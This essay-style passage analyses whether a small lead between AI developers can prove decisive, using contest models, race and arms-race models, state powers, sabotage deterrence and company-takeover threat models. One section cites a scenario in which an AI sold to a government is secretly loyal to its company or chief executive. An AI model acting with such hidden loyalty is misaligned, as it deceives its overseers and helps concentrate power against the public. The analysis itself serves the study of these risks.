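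Prices for a given level of capability have fallen quickly. Furman cites an analysis in which performance equal to GPT-4's costs $0.40 per million tokens, down from $20 in late 2022. He calculates that this is a fall of about 70% a year. The starting date is a few months before GPT-4's release, but a later start would make the annual fall steeper. He also notes that OpenAI's main subscription has stayed at $20 a month for three years while the product has become much better.

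Revenue can rise even when prices fall. Zhang and Zhang argue that when answers become cheaper, businesses switch to agents that reason for longer and use more tools, which consume far more tokens. If the price per token halves and token use triples, revenue rises by 50%. The price of GPT-4's level of performance is also a poor guide to what a developer can charge for its newest model. In the programming example, customers might pay almost nothing for a model that fails on 8% of tasks and still pay $1,500 a month extra for one that fails on 5%.

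### Two dominant companies or fierce competition?

Smith argues that the industry is starting to concentrate. In December he wondered whether AI might become a vital business with low profits, like airlines or solar power. By April he thought OpenAI and Anthropic dominated the business of making and renting out models, and Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up.

Smith's most interesting argument is about work in which the customer has an opponent. A bank doesn't need the best model to summarise its meetings, but if a criminal can attack it with the best model, it may need one just as good to defend itself, and both sides will pay heavily for each improvement. He expects the same in financial trading, litigation, fraud prevention and competitive advertising. θ could be very high in such work, because a model that was good enough last year won't be good enough against an opponent using this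 year's.

Furman, by contrast, writes that the leading edge of AI has become "fiercely competitive" instead of consolidating, in an article excerpted in RealClearMarkets' *It's Good That Competition In the AI Space Is Brutal* (2026). According to a summary by the Bretton Woods Committee, *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn't have been more wrong*, he bases this view on easy switching, open models and intense rivalry, and considers the companies' profits uncertain.

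The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Two companies can take most of the revenue and still compete so hard that neither keeps much of it as profit. Smith himself says that fast followers, including Google and Chinese developers, might catch up and drive down profits if progress slows, and that nobody knows how well protected the leaders are from competition. The accounts differ mainly on how long a developer can charge extra for having the best model. Profits on the newest models would be better evidence on this than total revenue or the price of old capabilities.

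Competition could also weaken with time. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* reported that the computing power used for frontier models had grown 4.1-fold a year for 15 years. At that rate, a newcomer that needs three years to reach the frontier will have to pay for nearly 70 times as much computing power as the leaders use today. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* warns that several internet companies that are now among the leaders in AI championed openness while they were growing, then closed their systems once they were dominant.

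Customers who build their own products on these models are especially exposed. Brookings reports that nine in ten start-ups in one 2025 group had built their businesses around AI from the beginning, and that nearly all of them depended on three developers. Those developers also make their own products, so they can compete with the customers who rely on them. A developer in that position could gain power over many other markets without being the only supplier of AI.

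Smith's argument about opponents matters most to A if A's tool is good at hacking. For six months, anyone who feared an attack by someone with A's model could buy an equally good defence only from A, so A could charge a high price. Once B had the tool too, these customers would still need the best available model, but they could make A and B compete on price. The demand Smith describes could therefore make the industry's leaders very rich without determining which of them stays ahead.

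## When a small advantage decides the outcome

While A has its tool and B does not, A gets 1.56 times as much done. That would barely improve A's chances in some contests and make A almost certain to win in others. An analyst therefore needs to know both how much stronger A is and how strongly the contest rewards the stronger side.

### Two formulas for the chance of winning

The most common contest success function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If A is x times as strong as B, and m is the decisiveness exponent, then:

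A's chance of winning = x^m / (x^m + 1)

| A's relative strength (x) | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 10 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 51% | 52% | 62% | 92% |
| 1.1 | 52% | 55% | 72% | 99% |
| 1.56 | 61% | 71% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With an exponent of 1, the contest is a lottery in which A holds 156 tickets and B holds 100. With an exponent of 10, B has almost no chance. For a developer that is only 10% stronger to win nine times out of ten, the exponent must be about 23.

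Zhang and Zhang use the same formula for market share, with θ in place of m. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, explains that the result can be read as either a chance of winning the whole prize or a share of it. B can stay in business with 39% of the customers, but if the winner takes them all, B has a 61% chance of ending up with none. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) recommends Tullock's formula for market competition and spending on cybersecurity, where each side usually gets part of what it wants.

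The 1.56 measures how fast A works relative to B, so it can overstate A's advantage if the contest depends on finished technology. Suppose each developer had already done five years of work when A got its tool. Six months later, A has 69.4 months of work behind it and B has 66, so A is only 1.05 times as strong. At an exponent of 10, that gives A a 62% chance of winning, compared with 99% if the ratio were 1.56.

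Hirshleifer's paper proposes a second formula, which depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio:

A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (A's effort − B's effort)))

Here k sets how decisive the contest is. The two formulas can give very different answers when both sides grow.

| Efforts of A and B | Ratio formula (m = 1) | Difference formula (k = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
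| 156 and 100 | 61% | 75% |
| 1,560 and 1,000 | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 1,156 and 1,100 | 51% | 75% |

The two formulas also give different results for a side that makes no effort. Under the ratio formula it always loses everything, while under the difference formula it keeps some chance of winning or some share of the prize. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits battles on open ground, with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thinks the difference formula suits conflicts in which the weaker side can hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. Most contests between companies seem closer to the second description.

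*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the difference formula to the dates on which developers reach very advanced AI. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so A's 2.2-month lead would give it a 54% chance against B. But if software capability doubles every month, the same lead is also a 4.6-fold capability gap, and the ratio formula with an exponent of 1 would give A an 82% chance. Readers therefore can't interpret an exponent or a value of k without knowing whether strength is measured in months, computing power or something else.

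### When the highest effort always wins

In an *all-pay auction*, everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. The ratio formula becomes an all-pay auction when the exponent is infinite. Amann and Leininger (1996) list lobbying and competition for patents among the situations economists have modelled this way. A developer that spends billions on a model and narrowly loses an exclusive contract is in much the same position as a losing bidder.

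A slightly higher final bid wins such a contest, but a better tool helps A less than one might expect. Suppose the contract is worth $10 billion and A gets as much from $1 as B gets from $1.56. B will never spend more than $10 billion, so A could guarantee a win by spending $6.4 billion. But if B expected that, it would spend nothing, and A would have wasted most of its money. If A then planned to spend only a little, B could outbid it.

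The solution is for both developers to randomize how much they bid, with A always bidding and B staying out 36% of the time. A wins 68% of the time and makes an average profit of $3.6 billion, while B breaks even on average. If A's tool made its money go only 10% further, A would win 55% of the time. So even when the highest bidder always wins, a small advantage in efficiency may improve a developer's odds without deciding the outcome.

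The result changes if A can commit its money first and B can see it. A spends $6.4 billion, B knows it cannot profitably bid more, and A wins for certain. With a 10% advantage, A would have to commit about $9.1 billion but would still win every time. A small edge is therefore much more decisive when a rival can see it and has time to give up.

### Races in which the follower gives up

The same thing can happen in a patent race. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found conditions under which an arbitrarily small head start lets one firm drive out its rivals. They call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a very small number.

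Suppose two developers, A and B, are racing for a patent worth $10 billion to whoever finishes first and nothing to the other. Each needs ten months of research at $500 million a month, and A starts a week earlier, a lead of about 2% of the work. If B works at full speed, A can do the same and finish a week before B. B would spend $5 billion for nothing, so it does best to stop at once, and A's one-week lead decides the race.

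Once B has stopped, A no longer needs to hurry. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner of a race for an indivisible prize often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. The developer that started first may not win, because the outcome also depends on how much each developer values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress.

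Fudenberg and colleagues also found that A's lead does not make B give up if B can *leapfrog* A, which means overtaking it without first matching everything it has done. Suppose B can try a different method for $1 billion. The method has a 20% chance of putting B so far ahead that A gives up, and B would then need another $2 billion to finish. On average B gains $600 million by trying, so it stays in the race, and A has to keep working at full speed.

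Uncertainty has a milder effect when progress comes in small steps. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap closes. The follower no longer quits at the first setback, but the leader's extra effort still tends to preserve its lead.

AI development is more like a race in which competitors keep overtaking each other than one decided by a week's lead. New models have often taken the top place on Epoch AI's index, though sometimes from an earlier model by the same company. A developer in second place still earns money from its model, so it has a reason to continue even if it never expects to lead. If A hides its tool, it may gain time, but it cannot discourage B with a lead that B cannot see.

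### When numbers outweigh quality

In war, the side with the better weapons may face a larger enemy. The engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote down equations for such a battle during the First World War. Each unit destroys enemy units at a fixed rate, so each side's losses depend on how many enemy units are still fighting. If A has N units and B has M, and e is how many times as effective each of A's units is, then A wins if:

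e × N² > M²

Under *Lanchester's square law*, a force's strength grows with the square of its size, because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more units.

If A and B have equal numbers and A's units are 1.56 times as effective, this moderate advantage lets A destroy B's whole force and keep 60% of its own. But B would win if it had just over 25% more units than A. If B outnumbered A by two to one, A would need units more than four times as effective to win.

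The square law assumes that every unit can fire at every enemy. If the battle were a series of one-on-one duels, B's spare units would have to wait, and A's units would need to be only twice as effective as B's to make up for being outnumbered two to one.

A third developer, C, can reverse the outcome. Suppose C has as many units as A and B each started with, and its units are as effective as B's. After beating B, A has to fight C with the 60% of its force that remains. C wins and keeps 66% of its own force. To beat B and C in turn, A's units would have to be more than twice as effective as theirs. To beat both at once, they would have to be more than four times as effective.

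Real battles are less predictable than these equations imply. Hirshleifer points out that in Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins, which corresponds to an infinite exponent. Studies of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War instead produced smooth curves, with some success even for an outnumbered side.

The equations also describe hacking poorly. Copies of an AI agent don't die when they fail to break into a system, and a defender who fixes one flaw can defeat every copy that relied on it. Having a million agents instead of a thousand may help to find a flaw but doesn't make the flaw harder to fix.

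### Winning by taking more risk

In the models so far, a developer either already has its strength or buys it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, developers can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

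A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the teams' *enmity*. When e is 0, teams don't mind who succeeds, and when e is 1, each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose A's capability is 0.1 higher than B's, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, B could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which it would prefer to losing. A can prevent this only by lowering its own level to 0.1, because B would then have to abandon safety completely to win. A wins the race and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

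In general, when all developers know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Even the smallest lead decides who finishes first, but winning with a small lead is much more dangerous than winning with a large one. In this example, the risk would be 50% with a lead of 0.5, and A could be completely safe with a lead of 1.

When μ is 2, the best possible team can be ahead of the worst by twice the full range of safety, and the paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster.

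| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when developers know their relative positions, at least if a small advantage decides the outcome. If developer B knows that it is just behind developer A, it can see that a small sacrifice of safety could put it ahead. If neither knows where it stands, neither can be sure that the sacrifice is worthwhile.

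Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain because a firm that secretly breaks an informal truce can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The two results differ because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that such a race leaves no room for firms to watch each other and respond. Real developers can respond, so transparency probably helps more than the older model implies. But it helps only if developers want to slow down together, and they may use the same information to judge how much safety they must give up to win.

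The models differ on what a developer does when it falls behind. In the patent race, it gives up because it would never recover the money spent catching up. In both main strategies that Fudenberg and Koh study in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it develops at full speed instead. A developer that is behind in an AI race may also take more risks, since skipping a safety test saves it money while everyone shares the harm from a disaster. An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a game of at least five rounds and uncertain length, and falling behind led them to choose the unsafe option. But players in a short game may be more reckless than companies with lawyers and insurers.

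*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the older model to two states that either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The pressure to race is strongest when the states are almost level. With a larger gap, the leader may find it rational to pause because it will probably win anyway, while the follower keeps racing for a small chance to overtake it. A leader that slows down for safety could therefore lose its advantage.

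### Four conditions for a small edge to decide

A small advantage is most likely to be decisive when the prize cannot be divided, the loser cannot try again, weaker rivals cannot combine, and winning one contest makes it easier to win the next.

When a prize can't be divided, a slight advantage is enough to win all of it. Many models of the AI race simply assume that the prize is indivisible. For example, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to human-level AI as strictly winner-takes-all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people may overestimate how much a country gains by racing. If they are right, a model with an all-or-nothing prize will exaggerate both the leader's power and everyone's reasons to hurry.

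A second round helps B only if B can start again on roughly equal terms, because a small advantage can become decisive when results accumulate. Suppose A wins each round of a contest 61% of the time. If every round starts afresh, B will keep winning 39% of them. But if the first developer to get five wins ahead eliminates the other, A has a 90% chance of eventually winning. If it takes a ten-win lead, A's chance is 99%, the same as in a single contest with an exponent of 10.

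The exponent can determine whether repeated contests make the stronger side richer. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) models rivals who stake the same fraction of their resources, with the winner taking both stakes. The richer rival therefore risks more in each contest. When the exponent is above 1, it wins often enough to gain on average despite the larger stake, but the poorer rival tends to gain when the exponent is below 1.

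| Condition | Market share | Cyber conflict | Military conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize cannot be divided | Rarely | For one system, but not for thousands | Often, if the prize is control of a government |
| The loser has no second chance | Rarely | Only if the damage is permanent | Sometimes, after an occupation or a disarming attack |
| Weaker rivals cannot combine | Partly | Rarely | Rarely |
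| Winning makes the next contest easier | Somewhat | Often, within connected systems | Often |

A market meets these conditions least well. Customers can divide their business between A and B, and each new model gives them a reason to choose again. Weaker developers can merge or share an open-weight model, although competition law may restrict mergers. Extra revenue does carry over, but in the earlier example it gave A only 8% more chips than B. Competition for an exclusive contract is more decisive than competition in the market as a whole, particularly if the contract lasts for years or gives the winner data nobody else can get.

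In cyber conflict, each attempted break-in either succeeds or fails, but an attacker usually has many targets. An attacker with a 1% chance of getting into each of 100 independent systems has a 63% chance of getting into at least one. A tool that raised the chance for each system to 1.56% would raise the chance of getting into at least one to 79%. The gain could be much larger if the systems were connected, because a password stolen from one might open the others.

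Defenders can often recover from an attack by restoring data from backups and sharing the fix for a flaw with everyone who uses the same software. But they cannot undo the damage if an attacker destroys something irreplaceable or steals a model's parameters. A small advantage in hacking is therefore most dangerous when one success opens many systems at once and the attacker can do permanent harm before anyone fixes the flaw.

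Military conflict comes closest to meeting all four conditions. An army that captures a country's factories and removes its government has won something that is hard to share and that it can use in the next war. But other states have good reason to ally against the victor, and Lanchester's equations show how quickly such an alliance raises the advantage the victor needs.

The side that wins battles may also fail to gain control. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that the United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. Iraq is a debatable example, since the invasion did remove the government. The people of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, have violently resisted attempts at contact, even though industrial countries have a still larger technological advantage over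 them. Mateusz concedes that outsiders have little to gain there.

The weaker side may care more about the outcome. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two equally able rivals compete for a prize worth 400 to one and 100 to the other. The first spends 66 and gets 93% of the prize, while the second gives up and spends nothing. A country defending its independence may be like the first rival even if it has fewer weapons, so a calculation based only on capability would overestimate the attacker's chances.

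### How decisive are contests between AI developers?

Nobody has measured the exponent for a contest between AI developers. Gan, for example, assumes that three competing developers would each spend half their computing power on research during the last stage before AI surpasses human scientists, then calculates how much a head start must matter for that choice to be rational. In the resulting model, a developer one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning.

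Developers might race because a small lead is likely to decide the outcome or because the prize is valuable, and this method cannot distinguish between the two. Gan assumes that the prize accounts for half of the industry's value. If it accounted for a quarter, the same behaviour would imply that a developer one year ahead wins 75% of the time. If it accounted for nearly all the value, the implied chance of winning would be about 44%.

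The uncertainty matters because developers also race harder when a head start matters more. Gan assumes, following a published scenario, that racing at full speed for 18 months carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a head start matters half as much, developers in the model slow down and take about 29 months, and the risk falls to 49%. If it matters twice as much, they finish in under 15 months and the risk rises to 81%. These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

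Market data could narrow the range for ordinary competition. Researchers could estimate how strongly customers respond to quality by comparing how developers' market shares changed after one released a better model, allowing for price and switching costs. That would reveal little about a contest for control of a government, which has few precedents and depends on strengths that no benchmark measures. A's tool might make A far better at hacking but no better at persuading officials, and a formula with a single number for strength can't represent that difference.

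An analyst who has to guess the exponent should calculate A's chance of winning for several values and then average those chances. If exponents of 1 and 10 seem equally likely, an advantage of 1.56 gives A a 61% chance with the first and 99% with the second, for an average of about 80%. Averaging the exponents first and putting 5.5 into the formula gives 92%, which makes B's defeat look much more likely than the evidence justifies.

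## What governments, rivals and suppliers can do about a leader

Even if A would beat B, someone else may stop A first. To do so, they have to find out what A can do, decide to act, and choose a measure that works quickly enough. A has its tool to itself for six months, so a government that hears about the tool after two months and takes three more to decide has one month left to act. It could close a building in that time, but a lawsuit would take too long.

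### State powers over a developer

A government can do much more to a company on its own territory than a competitor can. It can question or arrest the staff, search or close the offices, cancel contracts and forbid exports. In the first half of 2026 the American government stopped buying from one frontier developer, restricted its exports and threatened to dictate how its product worked.

In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a Friday deadline to allow unrestricted military use of its AI or lose its government contract. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) explains that officials also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put defence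 orders first.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* describes as a procurement blacklist. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California later ruled that the label was retaliation for public criticism and was not based on a credible threat. The government could therefore punish the company within days, but a court could undo part of the punishment.

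Cancelling a contract is a useful threat only if the state can manage without the company. The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions* reports that it was also negotiating with Google, xAI and OpenAI, and that xAI had already agreed to work on classified networks. Even so, the phase-out was to take six months, as long as A's whole monopoly. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran when the Pentagon applied the label. If A were the only company with a capability the army needed, cancelling its contracts would mostly hurt the army.

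The state could then try compulsion, but nobody knows how well that would work. Joel Dodge, a lawyer quoted by AP, says no government has used the Act to make a company produce something it considers unsafe, or to set its terms of service. The government would also probably need help from the developer it was coercing. According to Mondaq's analysis, developers build safety limits into a model through training, so removing them produces a different model, which may behave unpredictably.

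Export controls had a faster effect. In June, American officials, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said it would disable both for all its customers, including Americans (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Anthropic still continued the product line, releasing Fable 5.1 on 1 September (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here*).

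An export order is a weak way to stop A, though, because A gains most of its lead by using the tool itself. The order would reduce A's revenue but leave A with exclusive access. It could do more if it also restricted what A can show its foreign employees. American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, and many AI researchers are foreign.

In February the government wanted more access to the technology, and in June it wanted foreigners to have less. It was not trying to stop a company from becoming too powerful in either case. Both cases show that a government can act quickly once it knows what it wants, so its weakest point may be finding out in time that it needs to act. Segal writes that the leading developers understand their technology better than regulators do. He also compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research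 in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024.

Very few governments have these powers. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party commands China's technology companies. But a country without a frontier developer has no one it can arrest and no contract that matters to the leader. Segal warns that a company could cut a weaker state off from its models during a dispute over tax or regulation.

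### Chips and electricity

A developer depends on a small number of suppliers. Nvidia and TSMC dominate their markets, and Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15%. The US government can therefore exercise authority over most of the world's AI computing without anyone else's permission.

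Suppliers would slow A considerably by refusing to sell it new chips. In the earlier example, A and B each started with $50 billion worth of chips. Over the six months, A bought another $15 billion worth and B another $10 billion. If A's suppliers had refused to sell, A would have ended with $50 billion worth to B's $60 billion. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, B's 20% advantage in computing power would equal about two months of progress, almost cancelling A's 2.2-month lead.

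But the refusal takes all six months to work, and A can keep running its tool on the chips it already has. Switching off A's computers works at once. A company that rents its computing power can lose it in an afternoon, and a company that owns its data centres still needs electricity. Sites that use hundreds of megawatts are hard to hide. Some can generate their own power, but they still need fuel. These measures don't erase the model, so A could start again anywhere it found enough chips.

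A supplier may not want to act as a check on the leader, although people often count it as one. The leader is likely to be among a chip maker's best customers. Amazon and Microsoft have invested billions of dollars in frontier developers, so they gain when those developers do well. Google has a stronger motive to restrain a rival because it trains its own models, but it also sells computing power to some of its competitors. Suppliers will probably cut off a leader only when a government orders them to.

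### Rivals who join forces

B could also join with a third developer, C. If each has as many people and chips as A, together they can do twice as much work as A did before it had the tool. A now does 1.56 times as much, so the partners stay ahead if merging reduces their output by less than 22%. If A's overall multiplier were 3, even a perfectly efficient alliance would need more than three members to stay ahead. If it were 100, the alliance would need more than 100 members, which is more frontier developers than exist.

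Merging two research organisations takes months, and A's monopoly lasts only six months. B and C might do better to share whatever they learn about the tool, since that requires no common management. Competition law could hinder either plan, although a government could permit a merger or even order one.

A government that orders mergers may also end up helping the leader. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner (2025) imagines a company head who neutralises his competitors through government-mandated mergers. Rivals don't always want to weaken the leader. In February, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, questioned the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic while OpenAI was negotiating for military work.

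### Threatened sabotage

A foreign government can threaten to wreck A's project, even though it can't close A's offices. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states use this threat to deter one another. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), summarises the reasoning: other states could not accept one state's dominance, or the risk that it would lose control of its AI.

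A state that saw a rival approaching dominance would respond in stages, beginning with espionage and covert interference in training runs. If that failed, it could hack the rival's data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb them. Hendrycks and his coauthors think the major powers can already do much of this, and that a race for dominance would therefore provoke sabotage before anyone won. They recommend that states make the stages clear in advance and build data centres far from cities.

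The nuclear comparison is doubtful because losing a data centre is a much smaller punishment than losing a country, so the threat of sabotage must be far more reliable to deter the leader. If the leader gains G by succeeding and loses L if sabotage stops it, the threat deters it only when the chance that sabotage works is greater than G/(G + L). If dominance is worth 10 and a ruined project means a loss of 1, the leader has to expect sabotage to work more than about 91% of the time. If failure means nuclear war and a loss of 1,000, a 1% chance is enough.

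Critics can reasonably doubt that threatening to attack a leader's data centres would work. Progress in algorithms leaves few traces visible to spy satellites, so a state might attack years too early or a month too late. Even a successful attack may only delay the leader, because it can spread its chips over many sites, keep copies of its models and draw on what its researchers know. A state that bombs a nuclear power's data centres also risks retaliation, which gives the leader a reason to think the threat is a bluff.

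Sabotage can be useful even when it does not deter. A few months' delay might be all B needs, and a state can try covert interference more than once. However, a company under foreign attack will turn to its own government for protection, which would bring together the two parties that most need to monitor each other.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Pruet and colleagues think the closest historical parallel to AI's effect on world politics may be the beginning of the Cold War. From August 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. The US government's bombing survey estimated that it would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying about 2,100 tons of conventional bombs to match the damage one plane did to Hiroshima.

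The main limit was the number of bombs. The United States had 2 atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, according to figures its government later declassified. If each did as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb, 50 would equal roughly 105,000 tons of ordinary bombs, or about 4% of the 2.7 million tons that Allied aircraft dropped in Europe during the Second World War. Atomic bombs would have done their damage in days rather than years, and the newer ones were more powerful, but even the much larger campaign in Europe had needed armies to finish the war.

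American planners reached a similar conclusion. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon reviewed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected as many as 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect a surrender, and it thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States little influence short of war. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia with Soviet support in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States broke the blockade by flying in food and coal. It never tried to conquer the world, so restraint may explain part of the outcome, but judging by Harmon's figures, it would probably have failed if it had tried.

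A monopoly can be dangerous even if it isn't decisive. Basu points out in *How to stop the AI apocalypse* that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while no other country had them. This is only one case, from the end of a war that had already killed tens of millions of people, but it fits the idea that a leader acts with less restraint when nobody can retaliate in kind.

In some ways, an AI leader would be in a weaker position than the United States was when it alone had nuclear weapons. Several countries now have nuclear weapons and could threaten anyone who tried to dominate them. The American monopoly also lasted four years, while open-weight models have recently been only four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

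The differences that favour an AI leader are more worrying. An AI that does research can help build its successor, whereas an atomic bomb can't help design the next one. An AI workforce might also police cities and run ministries, jobs for which a conqueror with atomic bombs would still need millions of cooperative people.

AI could also weaken the nuclear threat by making missile submarines easier to detect. These submarines are a dependable deterrent because they are so hard to find, and navies expect to use each one for decades. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in submarine detection tenfold from 2030, which would bring a century's worth of progress by 2040.

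The comparison with the atomic bomb fits companies worst, because the bomb belonged to a government with an army and a tax system. A company that built something comparable would first have to deal with its own government.

### Could a company overpower its own government?

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, June 2026) argues that the leading AI company could come to threaten the United States. In Cotra's argument, if automated research turns a lead of a few months into a huge capability gap, the police, the army and everyone else might be able to defend themselves against the leader's AI only by using that same AI.

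Cotra describes two ways this could go wrong. If the company sells its AI to the government, the AI might secretly be loyal to the company or its chief executive. If the company keeps the AI for itself, it might quickly develop weapons that threaten the American military. She calls the second plausible and stresses that it depends on how fast AI progress becomes. In the earlier model, a lead of 2.2 months became a huge capability gap only when the returns to research were well above 1.

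*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes led only by the head of an AI company account for about 8 of those percentage points. Most of the risk comes from routes that involve a head of government. In the two most likely, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or an elected leader teams up with a leading AI company. The paper rates the company routes as less likely mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

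These numbers assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. If there were a 50% chance of both, the unconditional risk from the company routes would be about 4%. The ranges are also wide. They combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so the difference between 8% and, say, 12% means very little.

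The ranking is more useful than the percentages and is compatible with Cotra's argument. nonplus relies on a government that can see the danger and act on it. In Cotra's first scenario, the government loses the ability to act because its own defences run on the company's AI. In her second, it may not see the danger because the company never releases the model. Either would make the company routes much more likely, and both become easier as AI progress speeds up.

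Kokotajlo's idea of a company that captures the state from within falls between the two analyses. Burg and Jekielek (2026), in *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns*, quote him as saying in September that whoever controlled an "army of superintelligences" could control the country "one way or another". Outsiders might struggle to distinguish such a capture from nonplus's alliance between a head of government and a company, or to tell which of the two was in charge.

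State powers over developers can therefore reduce one risk while raising another. Suppose stronger powers cut the company risk from 8 points to 4, but also made it easier for a head of government to take over a developer, raising the other 15 points to 20. The total would rise from 23% to 24%. These changes are invented, but they show why powers that courts and legislatures can review are safer than powers that a president can use alone. One reader of Cotra's essay replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company takeover, and that it would also concentrate power.

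Cotra first proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. This would end exclusive access and let outsiders see what the company has, but if the model were very good at hacking, selling it would also help criminals. She also proposes training models to obey the law instead of the company. Both proposals need an independent party to check that companies comply. She is less keen on keeping several companies about equally advanced, because close competition leaves less time for safety and nobody knows how to arrange it.

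### How much late intervention achieves

Sytsma used his model of two economies to test what a follower can do after falling behind. He took the simulated runs that ended with a hundredfold income gap, returned to the moment when the leader first had five times the follower's income, and let the follower act from then on.

He tried two policies. *Full-stack denial* combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's technology and make it harder for the leader to turn income into new hardware. *Ecosystem containment* uses standards, procurement rules and platform restrictions to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years the model covers.

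| Policy | When the leader's technology feeds on itself | When only use, income and hardware widen the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. Acting earlier helped. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented about 25% of hundredfold gaps if the follower began well before the gap reached five to one.

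The 12% depends partly on the strength of the policy Sytsma chose to test. Strong denial lowers the number for how strongly a technology lead reinforces itself by 0.06, and he drew the positive values of that number evenly between 0 and 0.5. The policy can therefore bring only about one in eight of those values below zero. A policy twice as strong would presumably work much more often. Nobody has measured how much real export controls would change this number, so the table is better evidence about which kind of lead is easier to stop than about the chance of stopping either.

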